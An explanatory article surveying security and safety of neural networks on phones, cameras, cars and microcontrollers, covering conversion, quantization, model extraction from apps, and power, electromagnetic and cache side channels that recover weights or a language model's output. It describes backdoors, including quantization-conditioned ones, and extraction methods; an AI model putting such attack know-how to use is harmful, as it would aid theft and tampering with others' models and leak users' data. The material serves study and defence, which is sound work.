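# Security and safety of deep learning on embedded and edge devices in surveillance, mobile and autonomous systems

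## How a neural network is put on a device, and who can reach it there

Deep learning on embedded and edge devices means running trained neural networks on phones, cameras, cars, drones and microcontrollers (the one-chip computers inside sensors and appliances) instead of on servers in a data center. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights on example data until the outputs are good enough, and inference runs the finished network on new data. An *on-device model* is a trained network that the user's or operator's own device stores and runs. More than 250,000 apps use LiteRT, Google's software for running such models, according to the company's *Build once, run everywhere*.

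*Security* concerns intentional harm, while *safety* concerns harm from any cause, including attacks, worn sensors, faulty memory and a model's ordinary mistakes. If a car misreads a stop sign because someone put a sticker on it as a prank, the failure is both a security and a safety problem, but if the car misreads the sign because of mud, it is only a safety problem.

### Why developers move the model off the server

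When the model runs on a server, a phone sends a photograph over the network and the server returns the model's answer. The weights stay on the company's machines, so an outsider sees only the inputs and outputs. The company can log queries, refuse them, or replace the model with a corrected one overnight.

Running a model on the device means giving up much of that control. In return, according to Apple's *Integrating on-device AI models in your app with Core AI*, data stay private, features work offline and there is no charge per inference. Google also lists lower delay and power consumption, since data don't have to travel to a server and back. For a vehicle, the shorter delay may matter most, because a car at 108 km/h covers three meters in a tenth of a second.

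Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Edge Intelligence*, a survey of the field, point out two practical drawbacks of running a model on a device. The device limits how large the model can be, and updates are harder when there are thousands of copies to maintain instead of one. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, write that local inference reduces exposure to network attacks and narrows the attack surface to the device itself. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of attacks and defenses on phones, treat local storage of the model as a source of new risks. These claims are compatible because local inference exposes the user's data, such as photographs, to fewer people but exposes the developer's model to many more.

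### From a trained network to an answer on the screen

*BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, September 2026) describes a network trained to recognize 20 tree species of Bangladesh from phone photographs of their trunks. A bark classifier is not a high-value target, but the paper's measurements are unusually complete. The network has 2.96 million weights, which is small for an image model, and the version they put on a phone identified the right species in 95.91% of the test photographs.

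The first step after training is conversion. Training frameworks such as Keras and PyTorch include weight-adjustment code that a phone will never use. A converter removes this code and writes a file containing what inference needs: the operations in order, the weights, the input and output shapes, and often the list of labels. BarkNet-Lite was converted to an 11.32 MB file in .tflite, the format of LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), and its accuracy was unchanged at 95.91%.

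Other makers have their own formats. Meta's ExecuTorch converts PyTorch networks into .pte files. Apple's Core ML uses .mlmodel files, but in June 2026 Apple announced a successor, Core AI, according to InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026). Core AI uses .aimodel files, and Apple now directs developers to Core ML only for other kinds of model, such as decision trees (*Core AI*). Some developers use several tools in sequence. The face-recognition network in *FaceLiVTv2* (2026), for example, was converted from PyTorch to an exchange format called ONNX and then to Core ML. Recognizable file types help developers but also make it easier for anyone to find a model inside an app.

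The developer then packages the model with the app. On Android, Google has the developer put the .tflite file in the app's assets folder, so every phone that installs the app gets a copy. Apple also lets an app download its model after installation. Because Android phones contain chips from different makers, a developer may have to prepare several versions of one model, as Nachin, Desai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ExecuTorch*.

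A microcontroller has no apps, so the model is built into the firmware, the single program in the chip's permanent memory. Nachin and colleagues put a model that recognizes handwritten digits on a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a board with 520 KiB of working memory. The firmware took up 203 KiB, including 29.1 KiB for the model.

On the device, a library called a *runtime* opens the model file, reserves memory and carries out the operations in order. The app first shrinks a bark photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, and passes the resulting 150,528 numbers to the runtime. The runtime returns 20 scores, and the app shows the species with the highest score. On a phone with a Snapdragon 7+ Gen 3 chip, Ali and colleagues measured 20.71 milliseconds to start the runtime and 15.34 milliseconds for each photograph after that.

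They got that speed on two cores of the phone's general-purpose processor (CPU). Phones also have a graphics processor (GPU), and many have a neural accelerator (NPU), a circuit built for the multiplications and additions that make up most of a neural network's computation. Choosing among them takes one line of code in LiteRT, but the effect on speed is hard to predict. BarkNet-Lite ran slower on the GPU and needed up to a second to start there. On a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, Nachin and colleagues found that switching from the CPU to the NPU cut the running time of the small image network MobileNetV3 from 0.51 to 0.24 milliseconds, and that of ViT, a much larger network, from 64.97 to 3.81 milliseconds. *Phase Matters* (2026) reports gaps of 20 to 45 times between CPU and NPU for the part of a vision-language model that reads the image.

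When an accelerator doesn't support an operation that a network needs, which is often, the runtime runs that part on the CPU and copies the intermediate results across. For this reason, the runtime split ViT into 25 pieces on the Samsung's GPU. A model's intermediate values can therefore be in the memory of more than one processor during a single run, which matters to anyone trying to hide them.

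Neural networks run more slowly on the least powerful devices. The object detector in *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026) runs on a microcontroller with 1 MB of working memory. It takes about 2.4 seconds per frame and needs 411 KB of memory. An earlier version, made with a different conversion tool, took 3.2 seconds and needed 759 KB.

### Making the network smaller

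*Compression* means making a network smaller or faster so that it fits a device. Developers mostly do it by quantization, pruning or distillation.

*Quantization* stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. For a weight w the rule is

q = round(w / s)

where q is the integer that goes into the file and s, the scale, is the distance between neighboring values that the integers can express. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1. With 8 bits the integers run from −127 to 127, so s = 1/127. A weight of 0.300 gives 0.300 × 127 = 38.1, which rounds to 38. To use the weight, the runtime multiplies back: 38/127 = 0.299. With 4 bits the integers run only from −7 to 7, so s = 1/7. The same weight gives 2.1, rounds to 2, and comes back as 0.286.

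The rounding error grows from less than 0.001 at 8 bits to 0.014 at 4 bits. Rounding also turns different weights into the same integer. At 8 bits, every weight between about 0.295 and 0.303 becomes 38, and at 4 bits, every weight between about 0.214 and 0.357 becomes 2. Many different full-precision networks therefore round to the same smaller network.

Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* gives the general formula for converting a stored integer q back to a real value: real value = (q − z) × s, where s is the scale and z, the zero-point, shifts the range. The shift is useful for activations, the intermediate results passed from layer to layer, because many of them are never negative. If they run from 0 to 2.55, a scale of 0.01 and a zero-point of −128 use all 256 integers, and an activation of 1.00 becomes −28. For weights, the specification fixes z at 0, because a nonzero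 value would require the device to compute an additional sum over the activations at every inference.

A scale can apply to a whole layer or to a single channel, which is one slice of the layer's weights. For example, one channel's weights might run from −1 to 1 and another's from −0.01 to 0.01. If both share a scale of 1/127, a weight of 0.003 in the second channel rounds to 0, and every weight in that channel becomes −1, 0 or 1. If the second channel has its own scale of 0.01/127, the same weight becomes 38.

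For BarkNet-Lite, 8-bit quantization cut the file to 3.04 MB and the time per photograph to 5.71 milliseconds, but accuracy fell to 84.27%, so Ali and colleagues kept the full-precision version. They suspect that layers with very unequal channels caused the drop, though they did not try the standard remedies. The drop is unusually large. The survey *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* (2026) puts the usual loss below 1% for a well-calibrated model. Quantization also does not always make a network faster. On one processor core, the quantized network took 29.09 milliseconds with generic code, longer than the full-precision version, and 6.70 milliseconds with code tuned for the chip.

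*Pruning* removes weights or whole units that contribute little to the output. In the simplest method, the developer sets the smallest weights to zero, so that 0.30, −0.02, 0.01, −0.45 becomes 0.30, 0, 0, −0.45, and usually trains the network a little more to recover lost accuracy. The zeros save storage and computation only if the file format leaves them out and the chip skips them. Nachin and colleagues note that hardware support for skipping is not yet widely available on edge devices. Removing whole units avoids this problem because it leaves a smaller, ordinary network that needs no support for skipping. In a similar test of their design, Ali and colleagues left out the deepest stage of BarkNet-Lite and trained the rest from scratch. This removed nearly two thirds of the weights and lowered accuracy by about three points, roughly a quarter of the drop caused by quantization.

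*Distillation* trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student learns more from the teacher's scores than from labels alone. For example, if the teacher scores an image of lychee bark as 70% lychee and 25% mast tree, the student also learns that the two barks look alike. Deep BarkID, an earlier bark classifier, was distilled from a large network. Because distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, someone without permission can send a model many inputs, collect the outputs and train an imitation.

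### Three positions for an attacker

Huang and colleagues classify attackers by where they access the system: the input, the stored model or the execution. Most of the field's terms fall into one of these three categories.

An attacker who controls the input changes what the camera or microphone picks up, without touching the model or the device. The attacker usually does this with an *adversarial example*, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. How hard it is to make one depends on what the attacker knows. With *white-box* access, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can calculate which small changes to the pixels will shift its scores most. With *black-box* access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and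 Technology, classifies attackers by this knowledge, as CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* explains. An adversarial example made for one model tends to work on others, which is called *transfer*, so an attacker with only black-box access can practice on a stand-in model. This is easier still when devices run identical copies of a model, because an attacker can take the model from one device and use it to attack the others, which is called a *cross-device attack*.

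An attacker who reaches the stored model can copy it or change it. *Model extraction* means obtaining a copy or close imitation of a model without permission, either by copying the file from an app or by training another model on its outputs. The best-known change is a *backdoor*, hidden behavior that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, such as a particular mark in the picture. A *quantization-conditioned backdoor* is inactive in the full-precision model and becomes active when someone quantizes it. Because quantization rounds the weights, an attacker can look for weights that produce a well-behaved network before rounding and a harmful one after.

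The smallest possible change is a *bit flip*, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, by accident or by attack. The weight 38 from the example above is 00100110 in binary. Flipping the last bit makes it 39, which hardly matters, but flipping the first bit makes it −90, which changes the weight from 0.299 to −0.709.

In the remaining position, execution, the attacker observes or interferes with the device while the model runs, for instance by reading the weights from working memory after the app has decrypted them. A *side channel* is a source of physical or timing information, such as power use or radio emission, that reveals what a chip is computing. One defense is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory and code are isolated from the device's main operating system. A developer can run the whole model or only selected layers inside it.

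On phones, Huang and colleagues consider it less practical to assume that an attacker controls the input, because users normally decide what input their own phone receives. Attackers can often reach the stored model more easily, since the developer ships it to everyone. They can also watch the model run on a phone they own, but this is much harder on somebody else's. Research on defenses does not closely match research on attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and found that about a third of the attack papers concern adversarial attacks, for which they found no matching defense paper. Half of the defense papers address model theft.

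### A phone, a street camera and a car

On a phone, the owner holds all three positions. She chooses the input pictures, can unpack the app and search it for a model, and can run the app under tools that record its memory. The operator, here the app's developer, keeps the original model and can send out a new one, but cannot control what happens to the copy on the owner's phone. A passer-by can do little more than hold up a misleading picture, which can only have an effect if the owner points her camera at it.

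Suppose a city owns a street camera and a contractor operates it. The contractor logs in, installs new models and can watch them run, so it controls both the stored model and its execution. The city may not even have a password. The judgment that inputs are hard to control is reasonable for phones but wrong here, because passers-by largely control the input by choosing what to wear and whether to cover their faces. A passer-by with a ladder might also reach the stored model, but it is easier to buy the same camera in a shop and study what may be an identical copy of the model at leisure.

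A car's owner has physical access to the on-board computer and can open it up, as far as the manufacturer's locks allow. She is also the person most likely to be hurt if she damages it. The operator, which may be the manufacturer that sends updates or a taxi company with a fleet, could change the model in many cars at once. A passer-by who puts a sticker on a road sign changes the input to every vehicle that drives past, without touching any of them.

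Attackers can combine positions. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who extracts the model from a traffic-sign recognition system, adds a backdoor, reinstalls the altered model and then puts the triggering mark on real signs. Getting the altered model into a stranger's car is the difficult step. An attacker who instead uses the extracted copy to design an adversarial sign can skip that step, provided the stranger's car runs the same model and the sign still fools it while the car is moving.

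## Copying a model out of an app or a device's memory

Someone who wants to copy the model in a phone app can look for the model file in the app package, or run the app on their own phone and read the model from its memory. Neither method requires breaking into anyone else's device, because the app store gives every customer the same package.

### The file in the package

An Android app is a compressed archive that an attacker can unpack with widely available tools. Models are usually stored in the assets folder or among the app's raw resources, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), so the attacker looks there for a file with an extension such as .tflite. If the developer hasn't encrypted the file, the attacker now has the whole network.

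Some developers use less obvious names. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, checked 100 apps by hand and found 24 that followed no clear naming convention. Their scanner therefore also looked at folder names, file sizes and whether the app contained a machine-learning library. To tell encrypted models from readable ones, it measured each file's entropy, which depends on how evenly the 256 possible byte values occur:

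H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i. If every byte is the same, H is 0. If all 256 values are equally common, H is 8. Encryption makes a file look random, so encrypted models score very close to 8, while readable ones typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

Sun and colleagues ran the scanner on apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, and other teams have since made their own counts. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) searched the most-installed free apps on Google Play as of September 2021. In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran Sun and colleagues' scanner on Android apps from 2020 onward. The newest of these counts, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *THEMIS*, covers Google Play categories in which apps often process images.

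| Study | Apps searched | What the search found | Share unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 1,468 apps with models | 41% of apps |
| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 | 15,435 models in 1,511 apps | 61% of models |
| Nayan and colleagues | about 210,000 | about 16,500 models, 3,000 of them distinct | 49% of all models, 34% of distinct ones |
| Huang and colleagues, *THEMIS* | 63,121 | 1,366 models in 403 apps | 98% of models |

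The last column doesn't show a trend, because the studies counted different things. Ren and colleagues put 37% of their models in a separate class because common software could not parse the format, but those models were not necessarily encrypted. *THEMIS* searched for file names typical of TensorFlow Lite, so it would have missed an encrypted model with a custom file name.

Encryption is rare on Google Play, at about 2% of models in both counts. Sun and colleagues found protection in 26% of the Google Play apps that contained models, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores. Part of the difference may come from suppliers. Many Chinese apps license their models from SenseTime, a face-recognition company, and 79% of the apps using its framework had protected models.

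Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) made the first such survey for iPhones in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*. By September 2022 they had collected 2,907 apps and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. They had deliberately added apps likely to contain models, so the share of apps with models is higher in their collection than in the store as a whole. Of the 2,312 top-rated free apps they collected, 190 (8%) had models. They called models in Apple's Core ML format "gray-box", meaning an outsider could see the structure but not the trained weights.

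*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined the models that Apple ships inside its own operating systems, including ones that filter text messages or predict when a battery will finish charging. Most came from firmware that anyone can download. Of 1,137 model files and bundles, 368 contained weights as readable numbers. This count is approximate because the test sampled only part of each file, and in 43 of the 281 weight files that passed, the sampled values were all identical. The team also converted 155 of Apple's compiled bundles back into a form that ordinary developer tools can load and run. Quantization did not protect the weights, because an 8-bit weight is as easy to read as a 32-bit one.

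### Reading the model after the app has decrypted it

Encryption protects a model well against someone who only unpacks the app, and decryption takes little time. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds. They suspect that developers leave models unprotected because most protection tools work with only one vendor's products or one framework.

An ordinary processor can't do useful arithmetic with encrypted weights, and Nayan and colleagues consider methods for computing on encrypted data far too slow for real applications. An app therefore has to decrypt its model before it can, for example, classify a photograph, which leaves the weights unencrypted in working memory. The operating system would normally keep an attacker out of that memory on someone else's phone, but she can take control of the operating system on her own.

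Adding more layers of encryption doesn't change this, since the app has to remove every layer. Sun and colleagues found a loan app that encrypted each model, bundled the results and encrypted the bundle again, and they still recovered the models. Keeping the key elsewhere has a similar weakness. Apple lets app developers encrypt models with a key that comes from Apple's server. SecuRing's *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* describes how the security firm couldn't decrypt a model without that key, so it reached the model through the running app instead. To prevent this, a developer has to keep the decrypted model out of any memory that the phone's owner can read, which is the purpose of a trusted execution environment.

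The attack's success rate is much less certain than the usual figure suggests. Sun and colleagues reported recovering models from 66% of the apps that protected them, and later papers, such as *NeuroDeX* (2025), repeat the number. Of the 82 apps in the sample, the team got the machine-learning feature to start in 29 and recovered models from 18 of those, which is actually 62%. Many of the apps where the feature didn't start were banking and loan apps that required a local phone number or bank account, so the team couldn't test their protection. The models recovered from the 18 apps were found in 347 apps.

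When Nayan and colleagues tried the same extraction tool on ten encrypted models, they got no complete, usable copies. They ran into the same registration screens, and the tool had trouble locating the start and end of a model in memory. A year later, the *THEMIS* team recovered 19 of 21 encrypted models, against 7 of 21 with the older tool. They improved on it by watching the app while it used the model and filling in what the older tool had missed, such as the description of the inputs and outputs.

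These results conflict less than they appear to, because the apps were different and the newer tool handled only one model format and included a fix for a known failure of the older one. Samples of ten and 21 are too small to establish a general success rate. But most of the reported failures occurred because the app didn't start its model or the tool didn't recognize the app's code, and a persistent attacker who wants one particular model can often overcome both problems.

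Ren and colleagues' tool uses an app's model without extracting it. The tool finds the functions through which the app passes data to its model and calls them directly on the attacker's phone. The app itself then decrypts the model, runs it and returns the result. The attack worked on 1,250 of 1,511 apps (83%), counting only cases where the output matched the app's own. The success rate was 45% (38 of 85) for apps with encrypted models, 68% for apps with plain models and 92% for apps with custom formats. Custom formats don't prevent the attack because the app's own code reads them. The attacker doesn't get the weights, but she does get a working service that she could put on a server and offer to others.

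### Models compiled into machine code

Some apps and devices contain no separate model file, so a scanner that looks for one will find nothing. Their developers use a compiler such as TVM to translate the network into machine code for a particular chip, usually to make it run faster. An entry in a .tflite file might give a layer's dimensions and identify it as a convolution, an operation that slides a small grid of weights across an image. Compilation removes that entry, leaving loops that load, multiply and add numbers, along with blocks of unlabeled values.

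To rebuild the network, an analyst has to work out which code performs each operation, how the operations connect, what their dimensions are and which values are their weights. This is laborious but feasible, because a compiler translates the same operation in similar ways each time. REDLC, which Huang and colleagues describe in their survey of attacks on phones, learns to recognize operations in programs compiled with TVM. It then reconstructs the network in a form that the attacker can train further.

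A tool that relies on patterns in one compiler's output may fail on another's. *NeuroScope* avoids this problem by analyzing how the program behaves while it runs. For example, code that turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged is performing a common operation called ReLU, whatever instructions it uses. This approach works with more compilers and more kinds of chip. Compilation therefore makes it harder to collect models from thousands of apps at once, but it offers weaker protection for a single valuable model.

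### Imitating a model by querying it

An attacker who can't reach the file or the memory may still be able to measure the chip's power use or radio emissions. She can also distill the model without permission, by querying it and training an imitation on its answers.

A direct copy has the same weights as the original and makes the same mistakes. An imitation agrees with the original mostly on inputs like the ones used to train it, and the attacker has to find those inputs and pay for the training. An attacker who imitates a classifier of 20 tree species using photographs of only ten will learn little about how it treats the other ten.

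The owner of a model on a server can count queries, charge for them and cut off a suspicious customer, but an app that works offline may have no such limits. Ren and colleagues took advantage of this with an app that estimates whether a person is smiling. They ran celebrity photographs through it and trained imitations on between 3,000 and 24,000 of its answers. They then made adversarial examples for the imitations, and these tended to fool the original more often when the imitations had been trained on more answers. Collecting 24,000 answers would take about six minutes at 15.34 milliseconds per photograph, the speed that Ali and colleagues measured for their full-precision bark classifier.

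Nayan and colleagues doubt that the method is practical on small devices, because some 10,000 queries would raise power consumption enough that a defender could notice and stop them. That objection is reasonable if the device belongs to someone else, but an attacker can also run the queries on her own phone while it is plugged in.

Their experiments give a better reason for caution. They tested ML-Doctor, a published toolkit for imitation attacks, and reproduced its reported accuracy of 92% to 94% on research data. But only eight of the 3,000 distinct models from real apps were in the format that ML-Doctor accepts, and it could load none of those eight. They also tested two defenses that distort a model's answers to hinder imitation. Both worked on standard research models but failed to load the models from apps.

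Nayan and colleagues gave two graduate students up to a week to get each project working, and the students often ran into missing files, outdated libraries or hardware that was no longer available. A motivated attacker could spend longer or write new software, and might succeed where they failed. Still, the failures show that success on a research dataset is weak evidence about the models in actual apps.

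### Copies that don't work

Even a complete set of weights can be useless to a thief who doesn't know how to prepare the input or interpret the output. If the developer trained the model on color values between 0 and 1 and the thief supplies values between 0 and 255, the scores will probably be nonsense. Without the list of labels, the thief might learn that a photograph belongs to class 7 but not which species that is. The code that handles the input and output is often in the app instead of the model file, so the thief has to find it and understand it.

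For common tasks this is a small obstacle. Sun and colleagues judged that more than 81% of the apps in their study contained models that an attacker could use directly, because the models took ordinary images or video and ran on well-known frameworks. One exception was a malware detection app whose developer left the model readable but encrypted the list of its inputs, more than a thousand features such as the permissions that a suspicious app requests. The researchers recovered the list only after studying the app's decryption code.

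Unusual software can be a larger obstacle. A tool that searches memory must recognize a model there, and Nayan and colleagues expect this to become harder as new frameworks multiply. Huang and colleagues call theft "far from trivial" when developers use custom encryption or frameworks. A custom format can be a serious barrier to someone who wants the weights, but it offers little protection against someone who only wants the model's answers. The 92% success rate for custom formats in *DeMistify* concerns the second goal.

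### What a copy is worth

A copied model is worth roughly what a competitor would otherwise pay to license or build it. Sun and colleagues found that Face++, a face-recognition supplier, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a license that works offline. They estimated that developing such a model would cost $772,040, but this figure depends almost entirely on their assumption of a team of five engineers, whose salaries for a year make up $725,000 of it.

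Many models are worth far less. App developers often start from free models in Google's public library, as *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* notes, and some use them unchanged. Copying an unchanged model saves a competitor nothing, because the original is free. A company can also avoid paying for a model by using another company's license. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same license, including one license shared by 12 companies, and they suspect that much of this sharing was illegal.

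Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major companies whose apps had leaked models and heard back from five. One of the five hadn't known that its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect theirs.

A copied model may also expose information about its training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training set, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. If the model diagnoses skin cancer, the answer could reveal that someone was a patient. Nayan and colleagues list this among the attacks that a stolen model makes easier, although they didn't test it.

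A copied model with readable weights can be valuable to an attacker even if the model would be cheap to replace, because it gives her white-box access. Of the 1,468 apps with models that Sun and colleagues found, 872 used liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a living person and not a photograph. Loan apps use it to verify applicants. One such model appeared in 81 apps, so an attacker who copies it from any of them can study at leisure which inputs the other 80 will accept.

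## Reading a model or its data from power, radio emission and timing

An attacker who can't reach the model file or the decrypted weights can still measure the chip while it runs the model. For most phone apps this would be wasted effort, because the file is easier to take. It makes more sense for a camera, drone or car computer whose software is locked but whose case the attacker can open. A TEE does not by itself prevent such measurement, because the isolated part of the processor also draws power.

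### Why power use depends on the data

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage. Changing a bit moves electric charge, so the chip draws slightly more current when many bits change than when few do. For example, changing a register, a small storage slot inside the processor, from 00100110 to 00100111 flips one bit, while changing it to 11011001 flips all eight. The changing current also produces an electromagnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up.

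*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used two common rules to predict the strength of this signal. The *Hamming weight* is the number of 1-bits in a value and often predicts the signal when the value travels between parts of the chip. The *Hamming distance* is the number of bits that flip when a new value overwrites an old one. Neither identifies the value. For example, 3, 5 and 6 all have two 1-bits. An attacker therefore needs many measurements with different inputs.

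### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

A neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products in steps. In the simplest case, each step is

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

where xⱼ is an input, wⱼ its weight and sⱼ the running total. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous total has only one unknown, the weight. She runs the network on many known inputs and records the signal at the moment of this addition. For every possible weight, she then calculates what each total would have been and counts its 1-bits. The best guess is the weight whose predictions rise and fall most closely with the measurements, according to the correlation coefficient:

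r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

Here hᵢ is the predicted number of 1-bits for input i, mᵢ is the measurement, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages. r is 1 if predictions and measurements rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the weight is either 3 or 5, the previous total is 0, and the attacker takes four measurements:

| Input | Measured signal | 1-bits if the weight is 3 | 1-bits if the weight is 5 |
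|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 2 (3 = 11) | 2 (5 = 101) |
| 3 | 4.9 | 2 (9 = 1001) | 4 (15 = 1111) |
| 5 | 7.2 | 4 (15 = 1111) | 3 (25 = 11001) |
| 9 | 6.8 | 4 (27 = 11011) | 4 (45 = 101101) |

The correlation is 0.99 for a weight of 3 and 0.18 for a weight of 5, so she keeps 3, calculates the new total and moves on to the next weight.

A weight of 6 would have scored as well as 3, because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits to the left. This ambiguity usually disappears once the previous total is nonzero, so the first weight in a sum can be harder to recover than the second.

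Four measurements are enough here because the example has almost no noise. On a real graphics processor, hundreds of calculations run at once and each adds to the signal. The correlation for the right weight may then be tiny, and an attacker needs roughly four times as many measurements each time it halves.

### Three things to steal

An attacker may want a model's architecture (its layers, their sizes and their order), its weights, or the user's data. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered architectures. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) and *BarraCUDA* recovered weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, October 2026) recovered words that a language model wrote and the prompts behind them.

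| Study | Hardware | Position of the probe | Measurements | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurian and colleagues, *TPUXtract* | Google Edge TPU | Over the chip, heat sink removed | Up to 5,528 trial layers for each real layer | Layer types and settings, 99.91% accuracy |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Nvidia Jetson Nano | Between two capacitors, heat sink removed | Up to 20 million | 9,564 16-bit weights and biases from two layers |
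| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | Between three capacitors, heat sink removed | Up to 3 million | 316 8-bit weights from one layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | Over or beside the relevant part of the chip | 100,000 or 300,000 on average (the paper gives both) | All 288 8-bit weights of one layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop card | 100 cm away, behind glass | 2 million | One weight exactly, two others approximately |
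| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Under the board, at the processor | 120,750, mostly for training | Which of 50 known words the model wrote, 97.2% accuracy |

### The architecture

Layers differ in how long they run and the patterns they produce, so a recording of one inference shows roughly where each layer begins and ends. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combined electromagnetic emission with timing to tell architectures apart. Kurian and colleagues object that such methods work only on previously seen architectures.

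Their own attack reconstructs the network one layer at a time. The attacker uses the same kind of chip to run a trial model for every plausible first layer, and keeps the layer whose recording correlates best with the victim's. She then fixes that layer and varies the second. With 5,528 possibilities per layer, testing two layers this way takes about 11,000 trials, while testing every combination would take more than 30 million.

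The method worked on large, widely used image networks such as ResNet-50. It was harder to apply where a layer combined the outputs of two earlier ones, because the recordings looked the same whichever earlier layer supplied the second output. The attacker must also be able to load her own models onto the device, which a locked product might not allow. The researchers reported the weakness to Google, according to their university, NC State.

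A model's architecture is valuable to a thief mainly because the attacks on its weights require it. The architecture alone is not a working model, and many developers use a published one anyway.

### The weights

*BarraCUDA* was the first physical side-channel attack to recover weights from a graphics processor. Recording took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the newer Orin Nano. Computing each weight then took five or six minutes. At six minutes each, one machine would need more than 11 years to recover a million weights, and the target network, EfficientNet, has several million. An attacker can divide the work among many machines. The team concluded that a well-funded company or state would have the resources to extract all the weights, but that the team itself did not.

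Quantization can make this attack easier or harder. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, while the 16-bit weights have about 35,000 plausible ones. But the Orin Nano multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the results in a single instruction, so the attacker may have to guess four weights together, from more than 4 billion combinations. The attacker can avoid this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. This is easy in the first layer, where the attacker chooses the inputs, but hard in later layers, whose inputs are the outputs of earlier ones.

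*Kraken* needed far fewer measurements because it used more of each recording. The chip multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, and *Kraken* added up the predictions for all 16. When it combined three such moments from each recording, the correct value of one weight ranked first after about 10,000 measurements. The attack still relied on setting inputs to zero.

In the test at one meter, the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a group of eight, and searched for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. In three parts of a language model, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. The researchers say that exploiting the leak at this distance is not yet practical. However, an attacker might not need every weight, because many developers adapt a free language model by training a small set of additional weights, and only those are secret.

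### The user's words and pictures

Data can leak even when the model is public. The Raspberry Pi in the October study ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that anyone can download. To choose each token (a word or part of a word), the model condenses the text so far into 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state. It then multiplies them by a large table to score all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. This step takes about 22.5 milliseconds on the Pi, and the Pi's emissions during it depend on the hidden state.

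Alhalawani and colleagues recorded the model generating 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", turned the recordings into images of frequency over time, and trained an image classifier on them instead of guessing values one at a time. The classifier reached 89% accuracy with about 250 recordings per word and 97.2% with 2,000. Once trained, it needs only one recording to identify a word, whereas the attacks on weights need thousands or millions.

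The classifier can only choose among its 50 words, so the team also trained a network to reconstruct the hidden state, which can be matched to any token. For words not seen in training, the correct token was among the network's top 100 candidates in 67% of cases but never in the top five. This is too imprecise to read a conversation, though it could reveal the subject. The 50-word classifier also tended to give high-confidence predictions for medical words it was not trained on, and that high confidence would itself suggest a medical conversation.

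A further model used the reconstructed hidden state to produce a version of the user's prompt, which contained the right keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. The keyword was almost the only unknown, because every prompt asked the target model to say "hello" and one other word. The researchers also fixed the processor's clock speed and used an electrical signal to mark the start of each relevant step. They expect that an attacker could work around both conditions but did not demonstrate this.

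Pictures and other inputs are also at risk. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes an electromagnetic attack that recovers inputs from Google's Edge TPU. It notes that edge devices often process biometric features or medical images.

### Measuring from inside the device

An attacker can also read a model's data without a probe, by running a malicious program on the same device. The program exploits the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. In an attack called Flush+Reload, it removes a piece of shared data from the cache, waits, and measures how long it takes to read the data again. A fast read means that another program has used the data since it was removed. A language model looks up a different row of a table for each token, so the attacker can learn which tokens it is handling. Alhalawani and colleagues report that one such attack recovered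 up to 40% of English text.

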